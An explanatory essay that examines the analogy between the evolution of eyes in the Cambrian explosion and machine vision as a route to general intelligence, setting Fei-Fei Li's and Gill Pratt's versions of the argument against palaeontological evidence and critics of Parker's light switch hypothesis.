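# Is vision a route to general intelligence? The Cambrian explosion argument and its critics

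## The argument from early eyes to machine vision

The Cambrian explosion argument is an analogy between the history of animals and the development of artificial intelligence (AI). According to the argument, animals gained eyes about 540 million years ago, and most of the major kinds of animal appeared soon afterwards. Sight then led to nervous systems, purposeful action and eventually intelligence. Computers are now learning to see, so machine vision may lead to intelligence in AI, as sight did in animals.

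The best-known advocate of the argument is Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. She led the team that built ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition programs. The roboticist Gill Pratt published a version of the argument in 2015. Pratt and Li claim different things, and Li's version has changed over the years.

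### Two explosions and two kinds of seeing

The Cambrian explosion is the appearance of most major animal groups in the fossil record within a few tens of millions of years, beginning about 540 million years ago. The animals in each of these groups, called phyla, share a basic body plan. For example, insects, crabs and the extinct trilobites are all arthropods, and fish, birds and people are all chordates. The lineages seem to have split earlier, in the Ediacaran period, when most of their members still had simple bodies. The term "explosion" refers to the growth in the variety of animals found as fossils, not to a growth in intelligence.

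Sensing light is much easier than seeing shapes. An animal cell needs only a light-sensitive protein, usually an opsin, to respond to light. A flat patch of such cells lets an animal tell day from night or notice a passing shadow. If the patch sinks into a pit, the walls shade some cells and leave others lit, so the animal can also tell roughly where the light comes from. If the pit has a narrow opening or a lens, light from different points in the scene falls on different cells, and the animal has an image-forming eye that can resolve shapes.

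Li blurs this distinction when she calls trilobites the first organisms able to sense light. Plants and many microbes respond to light without eyes. Her argument makes sense only if she means image-forming eyes, because the usual advantages of early sight, such as spotting prey at a distance, depend on resolving shapes.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across the wide range of mental tasks that people can do, and a machine with this ability would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at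 designing machines, and could build a successor better than itself. The Cambrian explosion and Good's explosion have little in common beyond the word, but the analogy makes it easy to confuse the two.

### From robots to trilobites

The biological half of the argument comes from the zoologist Andrew Parker, whose light switch hypothesis holds that the evolution of image-forming eyes caused the Cambrian explosion. *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (Pratt, 2015) applied the idea to machines. Pratt had overseen the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a robot contest run by the US Defense Department's research agency. He called the evolution of vision one of the most provocative of many theories about the explosion, and reasoned that sight made animals far better at hunting and finding mates.

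Pratt based his case for robots mostly on other arguments. Computing, data storage and communications were improving exponentially, and he thought that two newer techniques, cloud robotics and deep learning, could turn this into a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth". In cloud robotics, robots share what they learn over a network, so a larger fleet gathers more experience and every robot in it becomes more competent. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on very large sets of examples.

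Pratt mentions vision almost as an aside. In a passage reproduced in the Afflictor blog post *Is A Cambrian Explosion Coming For Robotics?*, he credits Li with noting in 2014 that these techniques had recently given robots vision, the capability that may have played a leading role in the Cambrian explosion. It is unclear from his sentence whether the comparison with the Cambrian was Li's or his own.

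Pratt found it "hard to tell" how soon the explosion might come. He gave computer chess as a reason for doubt, since programs could beat the best human players but could not win at tic-tac-toe. He answered that programmers build the rules of chess into a chess program, whereas deep learning uses general methods with little built-in knowledge of any one task. Deep learning had also improved fast enough to surprise experts.

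By 2017 Pratt had made vision central to his argument. In a talk in Athens that November, when he headed the Toyota Research Institute, he said that AI researchers were beginning to make hardware and software that learn to see (Toyota, 2018). In his account, perception comes first, and once a car can recognise a person, a bicycle or a traffic light, engineers can begin "adding some smarts". Toyota's example is a system that takes over from a drowsy driver. He still expected diversification, now of machines and devices.

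Li's early version of the argument took up one sentence of *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022), which presented it as something that "some evolutionary biologists have hypothesized". Li and Krishna also argued for the importance of sight by pointing to brain regions that respond when people look at certain kinds of object. They took the existence of such regions as a sure sign that their function mattered in evolution. That inference is weaker than it looks, because literate adults also have a patch of cortex that responds to written words, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a region for it.

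In her 2024 TED talk, *With Spatial Intelligence, AI Will Understand The Real World*, Li expanded on the sentence. She began by showing her audience nothing, to represent an ocean that had light and life but no eyes. She then described trilobites, a burst of new animals, and a progression from sight to insight and from understanding to action, which together gave rise to intelligence. To illustrate the result, she showed a picture of a cat, a table and a glass about to fall. People who look at it grasp the geometry, predict what happens next and feel an urge to act. Li attributes this to spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. In her account, it drives a cycle in which acting on the world teaches an animal to see better, which in turn improves its actions.

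Li followed this with an op-ed in November 2024. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which she co-directed, lists it as *Fei-Fei Li says understanding how the world works is the next step*. On stage she had said that sight "is thought to have" ushered in the Cambrian explosion. In the op-ed, Li (2024) stated this as fact and wrote that the process took 10 to 15 million years. She also wrote that AI is going through "a modern-day Cambrian explosion", with a new tool appearing every week, and that large language models (neural networks trained mainly to predict text, many of which now also accept images) drove it at first.

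Li (2025) set out her fullest version of the argument in *The Next Frontier in AI*, published that April in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. She restored the "is thought to" and spelled out the steps. On this account, sight gave animals their first knowledge of something other than themselves. Once sight had spread, "the nervous system began to evolve", and animals came to make sense of the three-dimensional world. They then began to manipulate their surroundings, and all of this led to intelligence. The second step is the most open to objection, because an image-forming eye is of little use to an animal without nerves to carry its signals and act on them. Some nervous system must therefore have come before good eyes, or with them.

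Li changed her argument in November 2025 in a newsletter essay, *From Words to Worlds*, which mentions neither trilobites nor the Cambrian explosion. She still calls vision a cornerstone of human intelligence, but attributes its power to "something even more fundamental", namely sensing of any kind, "whether a glimmer of light or the feeling of texture". Layers of neurons developed between sensing and survival, and many scientists, she reports, conjecture that the loop of perception and action drove the evolution of intelligence. This history is more defensible, but it gives up the special place of eyes, on which the analogy with machine vision depended.

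The trilobite example came up again a year later in *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the historian Stephen Kotkin. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, released it on 21 October 2026. According to *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese digest of the conversation, Li said that the evolution of life did not start from language, and that intelligence began to evolve when trilobites in the deep sea sensed the first light and started to tell predators from prey.

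Li has a commercial interest in the question because she co-founded World Labs, which builds world models (models that predict or generate how an environment looks and changes, including in response to actions). The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $8.2 billion in stock (Evertiq, *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal*, 2026). By late November, Gioino's *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (2026) described her as AMD's new chief scientist.

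### The argument as premises

Neither Li nor Pratt sets the argument out formally. Put together from their texts, it looks like this:

1. The evolution of eyes caused the Cambrian explosion.
2. Sight led, by way of nervous systems and action, to intelligence.
3. The development of AI is like evolution in the relevant respects.
4. So machine vision will have a similar effect on AI.

The first two premises are historical, and either could be true without the other. Eyes might have set off an arms race between predators and prey that produced many new body plans without making most animals cleverer. Or eyes might have had little to do with the Cambrian explosion but favoured larger brains in some lineages long afterwards.

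The two premises also support different conclusions. If the argument relies on the first, the "similar effect" is a greater variety of machines, which is what Pratt forecast, whereas if it relies on the second, the effect is more intelligent machines, which is closer to Li's interest. Even if eyes did produce many kinds of animal, that alone is no reason to expect smarter computers.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the least defended. Li writes in *The Bridge* that a computer's ability to see is undergoing "tremendous evolution", just as the eye did in organisms, but she does not identify anything in AI development that corresponds to predators, prey or inheritance. Pratt does propose a mechanism, in which pooled experience could make robots improve faster as their number grows. But that mechanism does not depend on the comparison with the Cambrian, and it would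 work as well for robots that navigate by touch.

### Four claims about vision

The premises don't specify what vision is supposed to do for AI, and the texts contain four different answers. The trigger claim is that gaining vision sets off rapid growth in variety or ability. The priority claim is that vision is more basic to intelligence than language. The necessity claim is that general intelligence is impossible without vision or spatial intelligence. The route claim is that learning from images and video is a practical way to reach general intelligence.

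| Text | Trigger | Priority | Necessity | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt, 2015 | For animals, as one theory; for robots, vision is one factor among several | No | No | No |
| Li and Krishna, 2022 | For animals, as a hypothesis | Vision is "central to intelligence"; no comparison with language | No | No |
| Li, TED talk, 2024 | For animals, with a hedge | No | No | In part: AI advances by learning to see and act |
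| Li, op-ed, 2024 | For animals, as fact | Yes | No | Yes, as far as spatial intelligence |
| Li, *The Bridge*, 2025 | For animals, with a hedge | No | No | Yes, as far as spatial intelligence |
| Li, *From Words to Worlds*, 2025 | Only for sensing in general | Spatial intelligence is the "scaffolding" of thought | Yes, for spatial intelligence | Yes, with other kinds of data added |
| Huxiu, interview, 2026 | No | Yes, as the order of evolution | In part: a chapter that AI cannot skip | No |

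In these texts, the trigger claim fits animals much better than it fits AI. If language models began the modern explosion, machine vision did not. Li could reply that ImageNet helped to spark the AI boom, a view she also holds. Li and Krishna describe how a team using a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and how within a year almost every AI paper was about neural networks. So a vision project may well have started the boom, but it did so by showing researchers that neural networks work when they have enough data. A large enough success in speech recognition could have shown the same thing. By contrast, Parker holds that early eyes mattered because of what animals could do once they saw.

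The machine equivalent of the eye is also hard to identify. When the ImageNet contest ended in 2017, the best programs recognised 97.3 percent of the images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for people. If recognising objects counts as sight, machines have had it for nine years. Li would answer that labelling a picture falls well short of understanding a scene, and that machines still lack the link from sight to action. That is a fair point about vision, but it also means that people should start looking for the explosion later.

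The priority claim depends on what "fundamental" means. Li writes in the op-ed that an intelligence based on vision is "more fundamental" than the verbal kind because people draw much of their understanding of the world from what they see. In the 2026 interview, her reason is that sensing came first and language very late. Age alone proves little, since breathing is also older than language and a machine can use language without breathing. The priority claim needs a stronger premise, for instance that words get their meaning from perception, so a system trained on text handles words without grasping what they refer to. Li suggests this when she describes language models as "wordsmiths in the dark".

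Li's most definite claim about general intelligence is that spatial intelligence is necessary for it. She said in June 2025 that AGI would be incomplete without spatial intelligence, and she writes in *From Words to Worlds* that dreams of truly intelligent machines "will not be complete" without it. On a weak reading, she means that a machine that cannot judge space lacks part of what people can do, such as packing a suitcase or catching a set of keys. This is close to true by definition. On a strong reading, such a machine could not reason well about anything else either. Li leans toward the strong reading when she calls spatial intelligence the scaffolding of cognition and adds that it drives reasoning "even on the most abstract topics".

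Li's evidence for the strong reading is a few stories about discovery. Eratosthenes measured the Earth from shadows, James Hargreaves arranged spindles side by side to make the spinning jenny, and Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by handling metal models. Li maintains that text alone cannot capture any of these. The first case does not support her claim, because the whole inference fits in a sentence. At noon the sun stood directly over Syene and about 7 degrees, or roughly a fiftieth of a circle, off the vertical at Alexandria, so the Earth's circumference is roughly fifty times the distance between the two cities. Someone had to look at a shadow to get the angle, but a reader who has never seen either city can follow the reasoning and check it.

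On either reading, Li calls spatial intelligence necessary, and spatial intelligence does not require eyes. Her definition of sensing includes touch, and a person born blind learns the layout of a house by moving through it. Anyone who quotes her as saying that general intelligence needs vision overstates the essay's claim.

The claim that vision is a route to general intelligence begins with children. Li points out that nobody teaches a child to see, and that a child's eyes take a "picture" about five times a second, which adds up to hundreds of millions by the age of three. The figures are consistent, since five pictures a second over twelve waking hours comes to 216,000 a day, or about 237 million in three years. Li's estimate helped motivate ImageNet. While most of the field was working on better algorithms, Li decided to give existing algorithms an amount of data closer to what a child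 receives, and the approach succeeded.

Li now proposes to repeat the move at a larger scale, going from large language models to large world models. In *From Words to Worlds* she says such a model should generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, and predict what happens next when someone acts. She acknowledges that researchers have not found a training task for world models as simple and general as predicting the next piece of text is for language models. The internet holds enormous amounts of video, but video is flat, and programs must recover depth from it. She wants to add depth measurements, touch and computer-generated data, so even she does not regard images and video as sufficient. Her stated goal is spatial intelligence, which she considers only a part of general intelligence.

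### Li does not forecast an intelligence explosion

None of these texts contains a prediction that AI will improve AI in a self-reinforcing cycle. When Li writes that what took 540 million years in humans will take decades in computers, she is comparing the speed of evolution with the speed of human engineering. Zhao (2025), in *"I believe in humanity, not AI," Fei-Fei Li Tells NextFin Founder*, reports that she expects an "application-level explosion" of spatial intelligence products within one to two years. In *From Words to Worlds* she distances herself from extreme stories of both utopia and apocalypse, and describes AI as something people develop, use and govern.

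Li came closest to the subject in June 2026, when she told Scientific American that AI had completely disrupted software engineering and would do the same to other parts of research. AI that speeds up research could also speed up research on AI, but Li did not draw that conclusion, and her remark was not about vision.

Pratt's argument comes closer to Good's. Siegel (2015), in *Gill Pratt*, introduced his article to roboticists with the line that growth in robot capabilities, once it begins in earnest, "will likely be explosive", and the pooling of experience in cloud robotics does form a feedback loop. Pratt's robots share experience, but engineers still design the robots and their learning algorithms, whereas in Good's loop the machines take over the design. Pratt's loop can therefore slow down by itself once new robots mostly meet situations that the fleet has already seen.

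To get from machine vision to an intelligence explosion, the argument would also have to assume that machines which see well are much better at AI research than machines which do not. Neither Li nor Pratt offers this premise, and it is not obviously true. AI research consists largely of writing code, doing mathematics and running experiments on computers, and a machine can do most of that without vision.

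## Whether eyes set off the Cambrian explosion

The argument's first premise, that eyes caused the Cambrian explosion, comes from Parker's light switch hypothesis. Tanaka (2012) explains in *‘The Light-Switch Hypothesis’ and the Cambrian Explosion* that Parker accepts that most phyla split before the Cambrian, but thinks they still looked like worms. He asks why so many of them changed their outward form, and in particular grew hard parts, within a short time.

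### From the first eye to armour

In *You can see it in their eyes*, a newspaper article based on his book *In the Blink of an Eye*, Parker writes that about 540 million years ago a trilobite evolved an eye that formed images. Earlier animals had only simple light receptors. In his account, the trilobite could now search for prey from a distance, and it soon became the first active predator, able to swim and equipped with grasping limbs and strong mouthparts. Soft-bodied animals that it could see were easy prey, so natural selection favoured those that were harder to catch or eat.

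Some lineages evolved shells and spines, and some added bright colours that advertised the armour. Others became streamlined swimmers, evolved camouflage or burrowed into the mud. Prey also evolved eyes, which let them spot a predator early, and predators evolved sharper eyes and became faster swimmers. On this view, an arms race produced the many kinds of body found in Cambrian rocks.

Parker singles out sight because, he argues, the other senses developed gradually while vision arrived at one moment. He also thinks it the most effective sense. By touch or smell, an animal that stays still can learn about only one direction at a time, but with an eye it can take in a wide and distant scene at once. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wrote to Parker that the arguments seemed very plausible and that detailed genetic studies should settle the matter.

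The best evidence for the hypothesis is the quality of the early eyes. Schoenemann, Clarkson and colleagues (2021), in *A 390 million-year-old hyper-compound eye in Devonian phacopid trilobites*, write that trilobites had elaborate compound eyes from their first appearance, about 523 million years ago. A compound eye consists of many small units, each with its own lens. The oldest one whose inner structure researchers have described belonged to the trilobite *Schmidtiellus reetae*, and it closely resembles the eyes of many insects and crustaceans that are active by day. (The stranger eye in the paper's title, with a small compound eye under each large lens, is more than 100 million years younger and is no evidence about the Cambrian.)

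*Anomalocaris*, a swimming predator with two spiny arms, grew to more than a metre. Its fossil eyes from Australia, about 515 million years old, have at least 16,000 lenses each. Among living predators, only dragonflies have more, according to Tanaka. So some Cambrian animals hunted by sight. But these fossils date from more than 20 million years after the Cambrian began, which is too late to show how the explosion started.

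A second line of evidence is the success of animals that see. Of the 33 living phyla Tanaka counts, about a third have no specialised organ for light, and another third have only simple light detectors. Just six include animals with image-forming eyes: the jellyfish and their relatives, molluscs, segmented worms, velvet worms, arthropods and chordates. Arthropods and molluscs have more species than any other phyla, and Parker estimates that over 95 percent of all multicelled animals have eyes.

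The number of species with eyes is weaker evidence than it seems. The theory has to explain the number of body plans, and 27 of the 33 phyla lack image-forming eyes. Most of the species with eyes are insects, which appeared long after the Cambrian. Parker can reply that eyeless animals also had to adapt to being seen, which is consistent with armour and burrowing. But in that case, the number of species with eyes has little bearing on what set off the explosion.

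### How quickly an eye can evolve

Parker's argument requires eyes to have evolved quickly, and he relied on a calculation that the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger published in 1994. They estimated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would take to become a camera eye, the single-lens type found in people and fish.

In the model, as Tanaka describes it, the patch can gain resolution in two ways. Its centre can sink to form a pit, or its rim can close in and narrow the opening. Sinking helps more until the pit is as deep as it is wide, after which narrowing the opening helps more. A narrower opening sharpens the image but also darkens it, and eventually the cells receive too little light to use the extra sharpness. After that the eye can improve only by gaining a lens, a region in the opening that bends light more and more strongly towards its centre.

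Nilsson and Pelger divided this route into steps that each change some part of the eye by 1 percent, and they needed 1,829 of them. The total amount of change is then

1.01¹⁸²⁹ ≈ 80,129,540,

as if a single length had grown 80 million times longer. To turn this into generations they used a standard formula for how far selection shifts the average of a trait in one generation:

R = h² × i × V × m.

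Here m is the average itself and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit. The intensity of selection is i, and V is the spread of the trait relative to its average. Nilsson and Pelger set h² at 0.5, a common value, and chose low values of 0.01 for both i and V. The product is 0.00005m, so the trait changes by 0.005 percent per generation. The number of generations, n, then follows from

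1.00005ⁿ = 80,129,540,

which gives n ≈ 363,992. Each 1 percent step takes about 200 generations. For a small animal that breeds once a year, the whole sequence takes less than 400,000 years.

The estimate is conservative about the strength of selection. If selection were ten times weaker, the answer would be about 3.6 million generations, which is still short by geological standards. Other assumptions favor a short estimate. The light-sensitive cells and their pigment exist at the start, every change is the one that most improves resolution, and the whole population changes together. The model also leaves out the nerves and muscles an animal needs to use a better image. It assumes that sharper sight is an advantage at every step, which is reasonable for an animal that swims in search of food but much less so for one that sits on the seabed and filters the water.

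The fast evolution of eyes fits Parker's account of a sudden explosion, but simple light-sensitive patches are much older than the Cambrian. If such a patch can become a camera eye in under half a million years, good eyes could have evolved tens of millions of years before the explosion. Either they did and had no explosive effect, or some other condition was missing. Both possibilities count against eyes as the sole trigger.

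### Conway Morris's objections and the dates

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris reviewed Parker's book for American Scientist (2003). He thought its central argument deserved careful attention, but found the book muddled and the hypothesis no more convincing than earlier explanations of the explosion.

He first objected that trilobites appeared many millions of years after the explosion began, when it was "if anything, subsiding". Later dating supports this. *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition* dates the end of the Ediacaran, and so the start of the Cambrian, to 538.8 million years ago. The Natural History Museum's *Complex animals living millions of years before the Cambrian Explosion* places the explosion between about 539 and 519 million years ago. The table compares the newer dates with those in Parker's newspaper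 article, in millions of years ago.

| Event | Parker's article | Later dating |
|---|---|---|
| First image-forming eye | About 540 in one place, about 530 by his other figures | Oldest fossil eyes about 521 |
| First trilobites | Same as the first eye | About 523 to 521 |
| Cambrian explosion | About 530 to 525 | About 539 to 519 |
| Chengjiang fossils from southern China | 525 | About 518 |

On Parker's dates, eyes appeared first and the explosion followed within about ten million years. On the later dates, 16 to 18 of the explosion's 20 million years had passed before the first trilobites and the first fossil eyes appeared. According to Tanaka, Parker revised his dates in 2011, placing both the origin of eyes and the explosion at 521 million years ago. The revised dates fit the fossils only if "explosion" means the last few million years of what most researchers now call the Cambrian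 explosion.

Hard parts are also older than trilobites. From the beginning of the Cambrian, rocks around the world contain large numbers of tiny shells, plates and spines, called small shelly fossils. In his article, Parker dismisses the shells that predate eyes as soft animals that hardened after death, but it is unlikely that so many formed that way. Some of the spines look like the hooks living arrow worms use to seize prey, and some researchers regard the animals that bore them as the oldest Cambrian predators. Living arrow worms have only simple eyespots and find their prey mainly by sensing movement in the water. If their ancestors hunted the same way, active predation began without image-forming eyes, which Parker considers impossible.

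Conway Morris also doubted that an eye could act like a switch. Parker pictures a single trilobite opening its eyes on a world no animal had seen before. Conway Morris thought it far more likely that the first good eye came at the end of a long series of improvements to eyespots that could only tell light from dark. Each intermediate form is useful, and plenty of living animals get by with eyespots. He suspected that even Parker would not call a blurred view in shades of grey the trigger of the explosion, which left it unclear where in the series the trigger was supposed to come. This objection is weaker than the one about dates. Nilsson and Pelger's sequence is also gradual, with no single step at which sight begins, but all of it would take only a geological instant.

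To explain why eyes did not evolve earlier, Parker speculated that fog around the planet, or clouds of dust between the stars, had kept the seas dim. Conway Morris called these ideas "frankly fantastic".

His remaining criticisms are about cause and effect. He thought it entirely reasonable that eyes were one factor in the explosion, but held that nervous systems, brains and skeletons were plausible factors too, and that researchers constantly mistake effects of the explosion for its causes. An eye is of little use without nerves and movement, so all of these could have developed together.

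Conway Morris argued that Parker plays down other factors. For example, Parker attributes the seemingly slow pace of evolution in the deep sea to the dark, but food is also scarce there, the water is cold and the pressure is high. Conway Morris also argued that many of the oddest Cambrian animals are phyla in the making, with some features of a living phylum but not others. He thought this gradual assembly ruled out the idea that a whole set of body plans arose suddenly from near-identical worms.

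The trilobite specialist Euan Clarkson was kinder, calling the theory attractive and the book enthralling in Times Higher Education's *Testing times for tasty morsels* (2003). But after 45 years of studying trilobites, he knew of no evidence that the earliest ones were predators, and he thought Parker too quick to dismiss geological explanations. If the earliest trilobites weren't predators, Parker's theory needs another animal with eyes to drive the arms race. Tanaka suggests that bradoriids, small arthropods from the same Chinese rocks as some of the first trilobites, are better candidates because they had two large, forward-facing eyes. But they are no older than the trilobites, so they do not help with the dates.

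### The genetic record of light sensing

Li's remark that trilobites were the first organisms to sense light is wrong even if it is limited to animals. In *On the origins of arrestin and rhodopsin*, Alvarez (2008) searched for opsin genes across the animal kingdom and found them in cnidarians, the phylum that includes jellyfish and corals, but not in sponges. Since arthropods and vertebrates also have opsins, the simplest explanation is that all three groups inherited the genes from a common ancestor that lived before the first arthropods, and therefore before trilobites. Alvarez thought this lent "some support" to Parker. The finding shows that animals already had the raw material for eyes, but it also lengthens the delay that Parker has to explain.

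In *Molecular palaeontology illuminates the evolution of ecdysozoan vision*, Fleming, Kristensen and colleagues (2018) came close to carrying out the genetic test Crick had hoped for. They studied 218 opsins from the moulting animals, a large group that includes arthropods, velvet worms and the microscopic tardigrades. A copying error sometimes duplicates an opsin gene, and the two copies can then evolve separately until their pigments respond to different colours of light. An animal with two or more such pigments can compare their responses and see in colour. Dating these duplications therefore helps show how arthropod vision grew more complex.

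Fleming and colleagues dated the duplications with a molecular clock, which estimates the age of a split from the number of differences between gene sequences and uses fossils of known age to set the rate. They also built a dated family tree of living and extinct animals. If an opsin gene duplicated before a lineage branched off, animals in that lineage could have inherited both copies. The team could therefore estimate how many visual pigments an extinct animal had, although none of its DNA survives.

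The team dated the first duplication to 615 to 587 million years ago, the second to 605 to 577 and the third to 585 to 558. All three therefore happened before the Cambrian began. The team estimated that this system of several pigments took between 35 and 71 million years to evolve in the ancestors of living arthropods. Animals with more complex eyes had more pigments. *Pambdelurion*, an early relative of arthropods with simple reflective patches for eyes, probably had one visual opsin. *Opabinia*, which had five compound eyes, probably had two, and trilobites had four, enough for colour vision. Only a fourth duplication, in the lineage of insects and crustaceans, falls within the Cambrian, at 527 to 509 million years ago.

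These dates rule out the idea that light sensing, or even the pigments for colour vision, arrived shortly before the explosion. Even the latest date for the first duplication is 48 million years before the Cambrian, enough time for Nilsson and Pelger's sequence to run more than a hundred times. But the dates don't show when an eye first formed a sharp image, because opsins are pigments, and an animal could have had several of them in an eye that resolved almost no detail.

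The dates also depend on assumptions. Fleming and colleagues built into their clock an expectation that moulting animals originated about 600 million years ago, give or take 26 million. They took the oldest plausible date from a Chinese fossil site where no moulting animals have been found, and assumed that none had evolved by then. Oxford University's *New study suggests animals may have evolved vastly earlier than fossil evidence* (2026) describes research that questions the assumptions behind such dating and under which animals could be up to 200 million years older than their first fossils. If moulting animals also originated earlier, the gap between light sensing and the explosion would probably grow.

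Fleming and colleagues think vision probably helped shape the spread of animals in the Cambrian, because *Anomalocaris* and the trilobites had complex eyes. Eyes could have done this even if they appeared when the explosion was well under way.

### Fossils and eye studies from 2026

Several finds reported in 2026 add to the fossil record from just before the Cambrian. The largest is a collection of more than 700 fossils from Jiangchuan in southwest China, between 554 and 539 million years old. Researchers from Yunnan University and Oxford described it in *Science* in April. According to Oxford University's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals*, the fossils include relatives of starfish and acorn worms, early comb jellies, and worm-like animals with complicated feeding organs. The researchers conclude that chordates must also have existed, since the starfish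 line had already branched off. McIlroy (2026), in *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland*, describes a large soft-bodied animal about 551 million years old, which he interprets as an early relative of the comb jellies.

Parker does not deny that the phyla split early, but he says that they all still looked like worms. The Jiangchuan animals, however, have stalks, tentacles, attachment discs and feeding structures that turn inside out, so a good deal of variety in body form came before any known eye. Because these animals were soft, the finds do not answer his narrower question of why hard parts later became common.

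A larger analysis, *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, compares how fast different kinds of trait changed. Nervous system traits changed fastest in the late Ediacaran, while feeding and locomotion traits changed fastest slightly later, around the start of the Cambrian. That order would fit a hypothesis in which better senses came first, but according to the paper, most of these rates do not help choose between the competing explanations.

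Fossil trails that early animals left on the seabed give more direct evidence about their senses. Zekun Wang and Tianyun Shi published a study of these trails in June 2026. An animal that senses only what it touches wanders more or less at random, while one that detects food from further away can steer towards it. Wang and Shi simulated animals with different sensing ranges as they followed cues such as food. They described the shapes of the simulated paths with persistent homology, a mathematical technique that records how the loops and gaps in a pattern appear at different scales. One number from this description rose linearly with sensing range, so they could estimate how far a real animal could sense by measuring that number on its trail.

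They applied the method to 231 trails. Parolari (2026) reports in *Las primeras criaturas complejas no conquistaron el mundo solo moviéndose* that the range was under a centimetre before about 546 million years ago. It had reached about 10 centimetres by the end of the Ediacaran and about 15 centimetres, or 12 times the body width of some of the animals, by about 526 million years ago. Wang and Shi describe the change as an exponential expansion from touch, through short-range chemical and mechanical sensing, to long-range vision.

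This is the new work most favourable to Parker, because it places a jump in the senses just before the explosion. But the method estimates a distance and cannot identify which sense an animal used. Smell can also work at 10 centimetres, and no fossil eyes accompany the trails. Nautilus' *What Happened When the First Animals Started to Move* (2026) reports the researchers' view more cautiously, as "consistent with" simple photoreceptors and blurry vision. The trail-makers also seem to have been slow grazers searching for mats of microbes, whereas the light switch hypothesis requires sharp-eyed hunters.

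Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined small jawless fish from about 518 million years ago in *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period*. They found a pair of dark spots between the two ordinary eyes. The spots contain the same kind of pigment grains as the retinas of the ordinary eyes, along with a regular oval structure that the team interprets as a lens. They conclude that all four were probably camera eyes that could form images. In living vertebrates, the second pair survives as the pineal complex, a set of organs that includes the pineal gland and helps to regulate sleep.

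The fish came too late to have set off the explosion. They still help Parker's case because they show that two very different designs, the compound eyes of arthropods and the camera eyes of vertebrates, were both working well by about 518 million years ago. Each must have had simpler forerunners, which nobody has found as fossils.

The second study, described by Öz (2026) in *The Strange Origin of The Human Eye*, proposes what the vertebrate forerunner may have been. George Kafetzis, Nilsson and two colleagues compared light-sensitive cells and nerve circuits in living animals. They suggest that an ancestor about 600 million years ago took up life in a burrow, where it filtered its food from the water, and then lost the light organs on the sides of its head, keeping only one in the middle. In their model, better sight became useful when its descendants began to swim actively again, and the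 middle organ spread sideways to form two retinas and the pineal system. No fossil of such an animal exists, but the four-eyed fish fit the model because they also suggest that the pineal organs and the eyes share an origin.

If the model is right, it counts against Parker's argument in two ways. It dates the organ from which vertebrate eyes arose to about 60 million years before the Cambrian. It also reverses his order of cause and effect, with a more active life leading to better eyes.

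### The best defence of the hypothesis

Defenders of Parker can argue that the first image-forming eyes must be older than any yet found, because soft tissue rarely survives for 500 million years and the oldest known eyes are already elaborate. The gap could be large, since even whole animals may be missing from the fossil record for long periods. *Dawn of segmented bilaterians unveiled by soft-bodied fossils in microbial pseudomorphs* (Han, 2026) reports millimetre-sized animals with segmented bodies from the very beginning of the Cambrian, many millions of years before most unambiguous fossils of such animals. The journal's reviewers found the preservation convincing but wanted stronger evidence that the bodies are truly segmented.

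The defender can reply that Parker's claim was always about sharp images, so old opsins and blurry light detection don't refute it. *A Cambrian origin for vertebrate rods* also supports the view that sight with good spatial resolution gave Cambrian animals a major competitive advantage. In this version of the argument, some small soft-bodied animal evolved a sharp eye about 540 million years ago, and trilobites inherited or improved on it much later.

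This is the most plausible form of the hypothesis. No current evidence refutes it, but no fossil supports it either. It replaces a trilobite with known eyes with an unknown animal whose eyes happened to appear at the right time. Finding an image-forming eye from just before the explosion would strengthen it considerably. The Jiangchuan rocks are one place to look, because they preserve guts, feeding organs and organs of movement as thin films of carbon. Oxford University does not mention any eyes among the preserved organs. That is only mild evidence against Parker, since many of the animals lived fixed to the seabed and had little use for sight.

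The timing is also unresolved. Tanaka, who found much of the hypothesis consistent with the research he reviewed, suggests that the origin of eyes may be connected with the growth in body size and energy use between 630 and 521 million years ago. A very small animal has no room for a sharp eye, and chasing prey takes a lot of energy. If large, active bodies had to come first, the trigger was more likely whatever made them possible, perhaps more oxygen in the sea, and sharp eyes were one of the results.

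## Other causes of the Cambrian explosion

Oxygen is one of many rivals to Parker's hypothesis. In *Causes of the Cambrian Explosion*, Smith and Harper (2013) counted at least thirty explanations proposed within about a decade, from bursts of star formation in our galaxy to changes in how embryos develop. In most of them, one process was the main cause. Smith says in Geology Bites' *Paul Smith on the Cambrian Explosion* that these single causes almost always came from one discipline, with astrophysicists favouring astronomical ones. Parker, who proposed light as the cause, fits this pattern because he had studied colour in Cambrian animals.

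Part of the explosion may not need a special cause. If new species arise faster than old ones die out, and both rates stay the same, the number of species grows exponentially. A group that doubles every four million years goes from 1 species to 32 in its first 20 million years and from 32 to 1,024 in the next 20, without any change in those rates. Mitchell and Pates (2025), in *From organisms to biodiversity*, a review of the ecology of the period, accept that this kind of growth arguably requires no driver. Steady growth explains the number of species, but not why many separate groups grew hard parts at nearly the same time.

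### Oxygen

Large bodies, strong muscles and fast pursuit all use a lot of oxygen, so a shortage would have kept animals small and slow. Some of the best evidence comes from modern seas. Erwin (2015), in *Was the Ediacaran–Cambrian radiation a unique evolutionary event?*, cites a survey that found no carnivores among bristle worms in low-oxygen waters. More oxygen may therefore have made hunting possible, and hunting could have started an arms race whether or not animals had eyes.

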